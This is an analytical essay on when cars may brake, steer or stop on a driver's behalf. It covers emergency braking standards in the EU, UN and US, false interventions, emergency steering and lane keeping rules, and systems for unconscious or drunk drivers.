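Electronic stability control was already braking cars without their drivers' command before automatic emergency braking became common. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the front tyres slide in a left-hand bend and the car runs wide, the system brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose back to the left. If the tail slides out, the system brakes the right front wheel. It can also cut engine power.

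When NHTSA decided in 2007 to require stability control, it estimated that the system would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles. Only about 70 per cent of vehicles had stability control when the government promoted it through consumer ratings alone, and NHTSA used this experience to argue for a law on emergency braking.

Drivers accept stability control, which works the brakes itself, even when they cannot cancel the correction. But it helps them go where they are already steering, so they have little reason to object to it. Emergency braking changes what the car is doing, and a false intervention is much more noticeable, so the acceptance of stability control does not show that people will accept a car that brakes when they want to keep going.

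### What the law requires

The European Union's 2019 General Safety Regulation has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, and a version that also detects pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The driver must be able to override the system. UN Regulation No. 152 sets technical requirements for cars and vans, and UN Regulation No. 131 does the same for lorries and buses, whose drivers can also interrupt the braking.

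The American standard is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online code of regulations, demands more of the brakes and gives the driver fewer explicit rights:

| | UN Regulation No. 152 (original text) | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | No collision from 40 km/h or less; impact at up to 35 km/h allowed from 60 km/h | No contact from 10 to 80 km/h, or from 70 to 100 km/h when the driver brakes as well |
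| Driver override | Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency | No clause on override by pedal or steering |
| Off switch | Allowed, but it must take at least two deliberate actions and not work above 10 km/h | Banned, with a few exceptions |
| False interventions | Must not become so common that drivers switch the system off | Two track tests, with a limit on unwanted braking |

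The two American tests for false interventions have the car drive over a steel plate, of the kind road crews lay across a trench, and between parked vehicles. The car fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than the driver is braking. That is about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the deceleration in an emergency stop, so a car can brake noticeably for a steel plate and still pass.

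The system must work at up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian, although the top speed in the track tests is well below 145 km/h. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark, at no more than 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon.

The rule does not specify whether the driver can override the braking, which leaves an important choice to the manufacturer. In the tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so a car can pass whether or not it would still brake with the pedal held down. The rule does explicitly ban an off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, towing, and occasions when another system in use would interfere with the braking.

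It is uncertain whether all this will apply on time. On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed the two-year delay it had been preparing, which would move the date for most manufacturers to September 2031 and for small manufacturers to a year later. The title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final, but the regulator is taking comments for 60 days after formal publication. The manufacturers' lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025, as Harris and colleagues reported this spring.

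### How many crashes it prevents

In 2019 American police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. More pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes that year, 6,272, and about 76,000 were injured. These figures come from NHTSA, which also cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that automatic emergency braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50 per cent and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent.

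Newer evidence confirms the first estimate and casts some doubt on the second. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, matched vehicles' equipment to police crash records. In 2025 it reported that automatic emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2023. The reduction was 46 per cent in the oldest of these cars and 52 per cent in the newest. The systems cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only 9 per cent.

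Darkness probably explains part of this weakness. The 2022 IIHS pedestrian study found no evidence that the system helped on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. Yet 77 per cent of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. A system that works best by day and at low speed will prevent many injuries but comparatively few of these deaths, which is the strongest argument for testing it in darkness.

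Studies of this kind compare cars with and without the system, so part of the difference may come from who buys which car. They can also understate the benefit. Slowing from 60 to 20 km/h before impact may save the driver from serious injury, but if the police record the crash, it counts the same as one with no braking.

NHTSA expects its standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Those figures may seem low for a technology that halves rear-end crashes, presumably because most new cars already have some version of it and the figures include only the improvement due to the standard.

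### Braking for nothing

Nobody knows how often cars brake without reason. NHTSA's November 2024 reply to manufacturers who had asked it to change the standard, a second *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), concedes that there is not enough data to say. False interventions occur in current systems. Manufacturers have recalled vehicles because of them, explaining that a car that brakes unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind, and NHTSA has opened several investigations.

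Some of the most vivid reports of unnecessary braking come from heavy trucks, which are outside FMVSS 127 but use the same kind of technology. In May 2023 the regulator began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Truckers have also told the government that an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend can set off the brakes.

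Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how Carrie Moore's truck braked for nothing on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. Land Line is the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposes the proposed requirement for trucks, so it has a reason to choose alarming cases. The eighteen complaints also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted the trips on which nothing went wrong. But Moore's case shows how high C can be. For a loaded truck on snow, a needless stop can be as bad as the crash it was meant to prevent, though for a car on an empty dry road it is only an annoyance.

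The association's vice president, Lewie Pugh, told a House committee in 2024 that technology that works well on cars may not suit an 80,000-pound truck, because each load moves differently. A tanker of sloshing liquid does not stop like a trailer of paper towels. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for trucks, but it has little bearing on cars.

### What the manufacturers object to

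In a court challenge filed in January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation called the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. At the top of that range, the test driver also brakes. If the driver doesn't brake, the car has to stop from up to 80 km/h.

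The main dispute is over the words "no contact". Volkswagen and Toyota asked the regulator to let the car touch the target at low speed, for example at up to 10 km/h. Even this small allowance would help them. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 80 km/h, but starts half a metre too late, will reach the target at about 10 km/h. At 80 km/h, a car travels half a metre in about two hundredths of a second. No manufacturer can time braking that exactly in every car, so it has to build in a margin and brake earlier than the ideal moment.

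The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision when braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If cars of one model varied that much, a car at 40 km/h that braked 0.15 seconds late would still hit the target at about 19 km/h. NHTSA replied that each manufacturer is responsible for keeping its cars consistent, and that the standard does not specify when braking must begin.

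The same arithmetic weakens another of the manufacturers' arguments, that the no-contact rule will cause more false interventions. If a car were allowed to hit the target at 10 km/h, it could wait only a few hundredths of a second longer before braking. That can let a car pass a test it would otherwise narrowly fail, but it gives the sensors hardly any more time to confirm a hazard. The UN regulation, which allows a 35 km/h impact from 60 km/h, gives them about a third of a second more. Cars need to brake early mainly because of the high speeds in the American tests.

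NHTSA defended the strict rule on the grounds that low-speed impacts still injure pedestrians. In its data, an impact at 5 mph or less gives a pedestrian a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury and a 1 per cent chance of a serious or worse one. It estimated that allowing low-speed contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and 1 death. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 per cent of the standard's benefits for pedestrians.

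It had no comparable figure for false interventions, so it assumed that they would be as frequent under the new standard as they are now. It added that extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the standard's benefits, which are 17 to 21 times its costs. False interventions would have to wipe out about 94 per cent of those benefits before the standard stopped being worthwhile, so this is a good defence of having a standard. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the no-contact rule, because extra false interventions would cancel that rule's gain to pedestrians if they did only $179.1 million of harm a year, and nobody has measured whether they would.

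The petitioners had no measurements either. Toyota argued that a system can learn to allow for bends and parked cars but cannot predict what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back after the car has begun to brake. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which the car has only 0.35 seconds to respond to a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction, less time than a human driver following the car would need to react. These are plausible ways for braking to go wrong, but the regulator called them largely speculative because none of the companies could show that false interventions would become more frequent.

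Automatic braking can put the driver behind at risk, and this risk deserves more attention than it usually gets. If two cars are travelling at 80 km/h and can brake equally hard, the second needs a gap of 33 metres to allow for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Many drivers follow more closely than that. The risk is smaller if the second car also has automatic braking, and the regulator expects little extra harm because most new cars already have it. But people keep cars for many years, and drivers of older cars without the system did not choose to follow a car that brakes by itself.

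### Who answers for a false intervention?

The regulator plans to investigate cars that brake needlessly and, if necessary, have the manufacturer recall them. The Alliance considers this unfair because, in its view, the standard forces manufacturers to make their systems more sensitive, and the regulator will then punish them for the needless braking that results. It compared such braking to the injuries from early airbags, which inflated with a fixed and sometimes dangerous force.

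NHTSA answered that those airbags had to inflate that hard to meet the standard of the time, so the requirement itself created the danger. But no standard requires a car to brake for a shadow. NHTSA argued that a better comparison is an airbag whose inflator bursts and throws out fragments, which is an engineering failure even if the manufacturer was trying to meet a demanding rule.

The right comparison depends on how much the sensors can improve. If the sensors stay the same, the Alliance has a reasonable argument, because reducing missed interventions increases false ones. With better sensors, or several whose readings can be checked against each other, a car can brake earlier without making more mistakes. The regulator is relying on such improvement, which it can legally do because American safety standards can require technology that is not yet fully developed.

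In 2024 it looked reasonable to expect automatic emergency braking to improve. The IIHS reported that the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car from 70 km/h in every run had risen from 10 per cent in model year 2023 to 56 per cent in model year 2024. In the regulator's own tests, one car that cost less than the average avoided every target except in three of the five runs in which the vehicle ahead was slowing down, and in those three it hit the vehicle at about 5 km/h or less.

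Those runs are demanding. Both cars travel at 80 km/h with as little as 12 metres between them, and the front car then brakes at up to 0.5 g. If the second car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it must be braking fully within about 1.4 seconds of the front car starting to brake to avoid hitting it.

A car must also succeed in every run. The regulator refused a request to let cars pass with, say, five successes in seven runs. A car that avoids contact in 95 per cent of runs will almost always succeed in at least five out of seven, but it has only a 36 per cent chance of succeeding in 20 runs in a row. A single car that nearly passes is therefore weak evidence that the whole industry can comply.

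By November 2026 the regulator had largely accepted the manufacturers' view of the timetable. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests had shown that model year 2025 vehicles could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The regulator feared that manufacturers would be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. It also asked the public for data on false interventions, which had been missing in 2024.

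Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It notes that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of the system and that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the group suggests, because "some form" includes systems that would fail the new tests. The group's stronger objection is that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend even more on automatic braking.

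### Does anyone deny that a car may brake for its driver?

These objections are about how well automatic emergency braking performs, and a system that worked perfectly would answer all of them. If a car could always tell a pedestrian from a shadow, the Alliance would have no margin to worry about, Toyota would not fear surprising the driver behind, and Carrie Moore's truck would have stayed straight on the snow. Morrison, who wants to delay the standard, says that automatic emergency braking "prevents countless crashes". The manufacturers suing over the standard had promised to fit the technology before any law required it. There is therefore near-consensus that a car should be permitted to brake for its driver in an emergency.

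The manufacturers' request for an off switch comes closest to a dispute about permission. NHTSA rejected it, saying the standard already addressed their concerns. A driver might want a switch because his car keeps braking unnecessarily, in which case a system that didn't would satisfy him. He might also think he should have the final say however well the system works, but he could still agree that the car should brake if he has left the system on.

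The exceptions in the American standard show that agreement on automatic braking does not extend to drivers who have seen what is ahead and intend to touch it. Police cars may have a switch that turns the system off, presumably because officers sometimes need to hit another vehicle on purpose. The regulator does not require the system to work at 10 km/h or less, partly because some vehicles need to push things. Other drivers are assumed to want to avoid a collision, which is a safe assumption about a driver distracted by a shop sign.

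## When may a car steer for the driver?

A driver who is about to hit a stopped car can brake or steer around it. Under UN rules, a car may brake to a standstill on its own, but on a marked road it may not steer itself into the next lane, even if that lane is empty.

Only some kinds of steering for the driver are uncontroversial. In drift correction, the car guides the driver back when he strays out of his lane. In swerve assistance, the driver has begun to steer around something, and the car helps him turn far enough. In an automatic swerve, the driver has not steered, and the car chooses when and in which direction to steer.

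### The room a swerve needs

The case for swerving is that, at high speed, a car can steer round an obstacle that it is too close to stop for. If two cars 1.8 metres wide are exactly in line, one has to move at least 1.8 metres sideways to miss the other, and 2 metres leaves a small margin. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves ½at² in t seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, which is a hard swerve on a dry road, moving 2 metres takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, whatever the car's speed. The table compares the distance the car travels in that time with its stopping distance when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

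| Speed | Distance travelled while moving 2 m sideways | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 4.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.4 m | 12.1 m |
| 80 km/h | 19.9 m | 30.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 24.8 m | 48.2 m |
| 130 km/h | 32.3 m | 81.5 m |

The distance a car needs to steer around an obstacle grows in proportion to its speed, while the distance it needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. Below about 52 km/h, stopping takes less distance, so braking is usually the better choice in towns. At 100 km/h, a car 25 metres from an obstacle can still swerve around it, whereas full braking would only slow the car to 69 km/h before it hit.

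Swerving also lets the car wait longer. At 100 km/h, it must start braking 1.7 seconds before impact but can start swerving as late as 0.9 seconds before. The extra 0.8 seconds should mean fewer needless interventions.

This simple model makes steering look better than it is, however, because it leaves out the time needed to straighten the car. After 0.9 seconds the car is moving sideways at 4.5 metres per second, about 16 km/h, towards the far side of the next lane. If it then steers back just as hard, it needs another 0.9 seconds to straighten out and ends up 4 metres to the side of where it began, which is more than the width of a lane. To move no more than 2 metres sideways in total, it has to start steering back after 1 metre. The whole manoeuvre then takes 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 35 metres, and braking needs less room than steering at any speed below 73 km/h.

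The model also leaves out the tyres' limited grip, which turning and braking must share. On a wet road where the tyres allow an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 100 km/h takes 96 metres, while moving 2 metres sideways takes only 28. Rain therefore favours swerving by distance alone, but the swerve would use all the car's grip, so a patch of standing water could send it into a slide, and it would still have to steer back.

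Swerving too late is usually worse than braking too late, because the car hits the obstacle at nearly full speed instead of slowing down first.

### Who is in the next lane?

Unlike braking, swerving takes the car off the path the driver chose. It may send the car towards a cyclist alongside, an oncoming car or people on the pavement, none of whom were in danger before it turned.

Braking can endanger the driver behind, but that driver can protect himself by keeping his distance, as drivers are supposed to. A cyclist in the next lane can do nothing about a car that suddenly steers into the cyclist's lane.

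Swerving also requires more information than braking. To brake, the car only has to detect something in front of it, but to swerve it must also establish that nothing is beside it or about to be. If a camera misses a pedestrian and the car fails to brake, the outcome is no worse than in a car without the system, but if the camera misses a cyclist and the car swerves into him, the system has injured someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

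A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether the car checks the escape space before swerving. Suppose, as before, that a prevented crash counts as 50 and the jolt of a needless intervention as 1. Suppose also that hitting a cyclist counts as 100 and that a cyclist is in the escape space one time in ten. If the car swerves without checking, the expected harm to cyclists is 10. The swerve is then worthwhile only if 50p > (1 − p) + 10, where p is the probability of a crash if the car does nothing, so p must exceed about 22 per cent. If the car checks and overlooks only one cyclist in a hundred, the expected harm falls to about 0.1 and the threshold to about 2 per cent, almost the same as for braking.

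These numbers are invented, but they suggest that good side sensors would remove most of the danger to bystanders. The sensors would not protect a cyclist if the car detected him but swerved into him anyway because its software rated hitting him as less harmful than hitting whatever was ahead.

### What the UN regulation allows

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), the international standard for steering equipment, forbids automatic manoeuvres that lead the car to collide with another road user, with no exception for a less severe collision. It also forbids manoeuvres that take the car off the road. There was no standard test for the collision rule when the text took effect, so manufacturers had to satisfy the approval body with documents and other evidence.

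The regulation defines emergency steering as a function that detects a potential collision and steers the car for a limited time to avoid or soften it. The collision may be with an obstacle ahead or with a vehicle travelling in either direction in an adjacent lane. With a vehicle in an adjacent lane, either that vehicle is drifting towards the car, the car is drifting towards it, or the driver has started to change lanes into the other vehicle's path.

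Where the road has lane markings, the car must not cross them. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane can therefore move at most 0.85 metres to either side. On a side with no marking, the limit is 0.75 metres. Either distance may be enough to clear an open car door or a pedestrian at the edge of the road, but not a car stopped squarely ahead. So a car acting alone cannot make the 2-metre swerve that has a large advantage over braking.

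The car may cross a lane marking only to return the driver to his original lane, if he was changing lanes or drifting out of it when the car intervened.

The driver can cancel the manoeuvre by turning the wheel, which must not take more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Overriding emergency steering therefore takes little force, but doing so in time is even harder than with emergency braking, because the warning may come only when the steering starts. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will not respond until a 0.9-second swerve is over. He may also grip the wheel and resist out of surprise, and the car would register the same force as if he had judged the swerve to be wrong.

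The same regulation also covers planned lane changes, which the car makes after the driver indicates, and those rules give an idea of what a safe move into the next lane would require. The car must wait at least three seconds after the signal and may add no more than 1 metre per second squared of sideways acceleration. It must be able to detect vehicles in the next lane to a distance of at least 55 metres behind it. It must call off the lane change if a vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to keep a safe distance, which the regulation sets at one second's travel.

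Suppose that a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another is approaching from behind in the next lane at 130 km/h, a difference of 8.3 metres per second. The regulation assumes that the driver behind starts braking after 0.4 seconds, during which his car gains 3.3 metres. It gains another 11.6 metres while slowing to 100 km/h, and the cars must still be 27.8 metres apart at the end. The initial gap must therefore be at least 43 metres. An emergency swerve into that lane would need at least as large a gap to be equally safe, because no indicator would have warned the driver behind. The ban on crossing markings makes this check unnecessary, but it also rules out the swerves that would save the most room.

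The associations of parts suppliers (CLEPA) and carmakers (OICA) asked for rules on emergency steering. Their *Proposal for draft amendments to UN Regulation No. 79* (2017) was an early draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, all 34 parties present voted for the final version in 2018. This is weak evidence of agreement, because nearly every amendment to the regulation passes unanimously, including one that year about a flashing warning light. The later amendments that GlobalAutoRegs describes, up to September 2025, concern other matters, such as remote parking and planned lane changes.

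### Bringing a drifting car back

Drift correction avoids most of these difficulties because the car moves gently back into the lane it was just in. If a car is drifting at 0.5 metres per second and starts to correct when its tyre reaches the line, it can stop the drift within 0.3 metres at a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 metres per second squared, a twelfth of the acceleration in a hard swerve.

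The EU requires drift correction on cars and vans. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, says the system must be able to warn the driver and correct the vehicle's course by steering or by braking individual wheels. Between 70 and 130 km/h, it must keep the tyre from going more than 0.3 metres past a solid line. This applies when the vehicle drifts sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second, or up to 0.3 metres per second if it is travelling faster than 100 km/h.

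The requirement applies only on straight, flat, dry roads with markings in good condition. The system does not have to work for a tired driver on a wet bend, or on any road without markings.

At a dashed line, the car only has to warn the driver. Drivers are allowed to cross dashed lines, and the Commission considers it particularly difficult for current technology to tell whether a driver means to cross. It fears that needless corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off, which would also remove its benefit at solid lines.

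The Commission gives no figure for how many drivers would switch the system off, but an example shows how many would be too many. Suppose that correcting only at solid lines would prevent 20 of every 100 drift crashes, and that correcting at dashed lines as well would prevent 30. If the extra corrections led more than a third of drivers to switch the system off, it would prevent fewer than 20 crashes, and correcting only at solid lines would be better, provided that drivers left that system on. As with emergency braking, switching the system off takes at least two deliberate actions and lasts only until the next start.

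A driver might also let the car keep correcting him instead of steering, because he is lazy or falling asleep. If the car corrects him twice within three minutes and he has not steered during the correction, a warning sounds. The warning at the third correction must last at least ten seconds longer than at the second. A warning also sounds if a correction lasts more than ten seconds, unless the driver does something to show he means to leave the lane.

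Other countries are following the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* records a 37 to 0 vote to turn the European rules into a UN regulation, and lists it as in force since January 2026. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025) is a draft of a similar standard. The laws are more informative than the vote, because they show that the EU requires cars to have drift correction, whereas UN Regulation No. 79 only sets conditions for cars whose manufacturers choose to fit emergency steering.

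### Beyond the legal minimum

Manufacturers also design their cars to do well in consumer ratings, and some rating tests go further than European law. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2024) is a draft of the tests that this European safety-rating programme planned to use from January 2026, subject to minor changes. The tests cover drifting off the edge of the road and over a dashed centre line towards a car or motorcycle. In the head-on test, both cars travel at the same speed, between 50 and 100 km/h, and will collide unless the drifting car corrects itself.

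European law requires only a warning in the head-on case, because the line is dashed. But the oncoming car is a much better reason to intervene than the lane marking. A driver who crosses a dashed line may well mean to, but he almost certainly does not mean to hit someone head-on. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, they approach each other at 44 metres per second, which leaves him little time to act on a warning.

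Euro NCAP also measures how the correction would feel to the driver. The laboratory drives the same path with the system off and then on, and compares the force needed at the steering wheel. In another test, the car holds its course across the line at 70 km/h while the laboratory measures how long the system keeps resisting. If a car adjusts its corrections to the driver's attention, the laboratory tests it with both attentive and inattentive drivers.

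Euro NCAP said when it announced the 2026 changes that smooth and intuitive operation would now count towards a car's score because consumers were concerned about intrusive or unpredictable interventions. This is good evidence that some drivers dislike the corrections, but it doesn't show how many dislike them or switch them off. Euro NCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a later version of the tests, still defines emergency lane keeping as on by default, so a driver who finds it intrusive has to switch it off on every trip.

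### When the driver meant to leave his lane

Drift correction is the gentlest form of automatic steering, but it can still endanger other people when the driver is leaving his lane on purpose. To give a cyclist room, he may move out by a metre over two or three seconds. That is about 0.4 metres per second, well within the range of drifts that a European car must be able to correct. If the line beside him is solid and the system mistakes him for a drowsy driver, it will steer him back towards the cyclist.

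The European Commission requires manufacturers to design their systems to minimise such corrections and to explain to the approval body how the car recognises a deliberate manoeuvre. The indicator is an obvious sign of one, but a driver passing a cyclist may not use it. If the car still corrects a deliberate manoeuvre, the driver can override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons. The same limit applies to emergency steering, but here the driver has a better chance of overriding the car in time because the correction is slow and he is already holding the wheel.

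A car can recognise a sudden swerve more easily than a drift. A car accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared reaches a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second in a tenth of a second, and soon moves sideways far faster than a drifting car. This matters because a driver who is steering round an object into a clear lane should be left alone, as the ethicists agreed in GenEth's first case. Under the 2008 text of the steering regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver can override steering assistance at all times, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

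A driver who signals a lane change has chosen to leave his lane. Even so, Euro NCAP's draft includes tests in which he does this while another car is overtaking him 10 km/h faster, and his own car is meant to steer him back. In Inagaki's terms, the car is correcting a commission, not an omission. This is still easy to defend, because the driver is mistaken about what is beside him and would change his mind if he looked.

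Steering a driver back into his lane is harder to defend if he is changing lanes because a lorry has stopped ahead. It protects the people in the car beside him but sends him towards the lorry, and he would be right to object if it is too late to brake.

### Helping a driver who has begun to swerve

Swerve assistance does for steering what brake assist does for braking. A driver who sees an obstacle late may turn the wheel too little to miss it, or turn hard enough but then fail to straighten up. The car can calculate a path round the obstacle and help the driver follow it, either by adding force to the steering or by braking the wheels on one side. At 100 km/h, a car that accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared travels 32 metres forward while moving 2 metres sideways. At 5 metres per second squared, it travels 25 metres forward.

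A car that strengthens a swerve the driver has begun does not have to choose whom to endanger, because the driver has already chosen which way to swerve. The comparison with brake assist is imperfect, though, because a driver can panic and swerve the wrong way. If he turns towards a cyclist he has not seen, a car that strengthens every swerve will make the collision more likely. The car should help only when its sensors show that the way is clear.

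If the path of the driver's swerve is not clear, the designer has to decide whether the car should just withhold its help or steer against him. Withholding help leaves his swerve unchanged. Steering against him might save the cyclist, but it could also put the car back on course for the obstacle. The case for assisting a swerve is much simpler than the case for resisting one, and agreement about the first should not count as agreement about the second.

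The car's systems must not work against each other. A lane-keeping system that treated an emergency swerve as drift would steer the car back towards the obstacle. European rules therefore let lane keeping suspend itself while emergency steering, emergency braking or stability control is acting.

### How far the agreement goes

Nearly everyone accepts drift correction. The complaints about it concern cars that correct drivers who meant to move, and a system that always recognised a driver's intentions would resolve them. The agreement covers a driver who is leaving his lane by accident or is about to hit a vehicle he has not noticed, provided that the car only returns him to his own lane and he can easily overpower it. It probably extends to swerve assistance when the way is clear, since the driver has already decided to swerve. That judgement has less legal support, because the UN definition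 of emergency steering does not mention a driver who is already steering round an obstacle.

Regulators also accept small automatic swerves, but only because the car stays in its lane or moves less than a metre. Larger swerves remain disputed. If the next lane is certainly empty, a driver about to hit a lorry would probably not object to the car using it, and the UN ban looks like a precaution against imperfect sensors. If someone is in that lane, better sensors cannot resolve the dispute, because the car would still be shifting the danger to a person who had been safe.

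## What should a car do if the driver is unconscious or drunk?

Suppose a driver has a seizure on a motorway at 100 km/h. His hands slip off the wheel and the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, so from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane it reaches the marking in less than two seconds. Automatic emergency braking acts only if there is an obstacle ahead. Drift correction steers the car back into its lane but does not slow it down. To protect him and the people around him, the car has to detect that nobody is driving and then stop.

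A drunk driver poses a different problem from an unconscious one because he is awake, has chosen to drive and may resist. Hardly anyone objects to a car stopping itself when its driver is unconscious, but the US Congress is still arguing about whether cars should stop drunk drivers.

### How a car checks whether its driver is conscious

No sensor in a car detects unconsciousness directly. The steering system can measure the small forces of the driver's hands on the wheel, and an infrared camera can track the driver's eyelids and head angle. Neither method is conclusive, because a driver on a straight road may hold the wheel so lightly that the system detects no force, and dark glasses can hide the driver's eyes from the camera.

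Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and other carmakers sell systems that test whether the driver responds to a series of warnings. The car shows a message, then sounds an alert, and then may jerk the brakes or tug the seat belt. If the driver still does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights, slows down in its lane and stops.

Under the 2018 text of UN Regulation No. 79, a car that is keeping itself in lane must show a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver taking his hands off the wheel, and add a sound within 30 seconds. If he does not respond, the lane keeping must switch itself off within another 30 seconds, with an emergency sound that lasts at least five seconds or until he takes the wheel. By then a car at 100 km/h may have travelled 1.7 kilometres. Switching off makes sense if the driver is lazy, because it forces him to steer, but if he is unconscious it leaves nothing to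 keep the car in its lane.

A later amendment allows a car to steer itself to a stop once it has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive. It must stop in a "target stop area", which can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. The amendment sets conditions for carmakers that offer this function but does not require them to offer it.

### Why the autonomy objection has little force

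An unconscious driver's failure to steer is an omission in Inagaki's sense, so the car doesn't override any decision by the driver when it stops. The driver can't be asked, but would almost certainly want the car to stop.

The driver can also cancel the stop if the car is wrong about his condition. If he is awake, he has had several warnings and only has to take the wheel. Override is therefore more useful here than in emergency braking, where he has only a second or two to judge the situation. Cancelling the stop is also good evidence that he is conscious.

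Force on the pedal or wheel does not always mean that the driver is fit to drive. A seizure can stiffen a driver's leg against the accelerator, and someone with very low blood sugar may grip the wheel and steer badly while barely aware of where they are. A car that treats any such force as a driver override would return control to both drivers. It would be safer to require a sign of deliberate driving, such as a few seconds of steering that follows the road, although a driver who has just woken from a doze may fail that test at first.

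### In the lane or on the shoulder?

A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 7 seconds and is then an obstacle in a motorway lane. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 136 metres to stop. That driver can usually see that far on a clear day, but perhaps not at night around a bend. The unconscious driver also needs medical help, and people on foot can reach a hard shoulder far more safely than a middle lane.

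The car may have to cross other lanes to reach the shoulder. That was the main objection to automatic swerves, but it is much weaker here because the car is not about to hit anything and can signal, slow down gradually and wait for a gap. If it takes 30 seconds to find one at 80 km/h, the car travels about 670 metres with nobody supervising it. It therefore needs sensors that look behind and to the side, and it has to tell an empty shoulder from one where somebody is changing a tyre.

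If the car cannot reliably reach the shoulder, it should stop in its lane, which is still better than carrying on with nobody steering. Almost everyone agrees that a car may stop when its driver is unconscious, but there is no settled view on where. People disagree about when it should try for the shoulder because they disagree about what its sensors and software can do.

### What Section 24220 requires

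In 2023, 12,429 Americans died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, the usual legal limit in the United States. That was about 30 per cent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helps to cause 94 per cent of such crashes.

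Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, orders NHTSA to write a safety standard requiring technology against drunk and impaired driving in new passenger vehicles. Carmakers could comply in either of two ways, or combine them:

- The car monitors how the driver performs, accurately identifies whether he "may be impaired", and prevents or limits the car's operation if it detects impairment.
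- The car accurately detects whether his blood alcohol is at or above the limit, and prevents or limits its operation if it is.

Both kinds of system must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean they work without direct action from the people in the car. That rules out requiring the driver to blow into a tube. Sensors could instead sample the air near the driver's face, or shine light into his skin when he touches the start button.

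The law would leave the decision to restrict a driver to the car's own software, as Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) explains. It does not give the police or anyone else a way to turn off a car remotely. Some opponents have suggested that it does. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that the government could disable vehicles remotely, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida warned of cars that the government controls, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) also opposes the requirement but grants that it includes no universal remote control and does not make a car shut itself down on the interstate.

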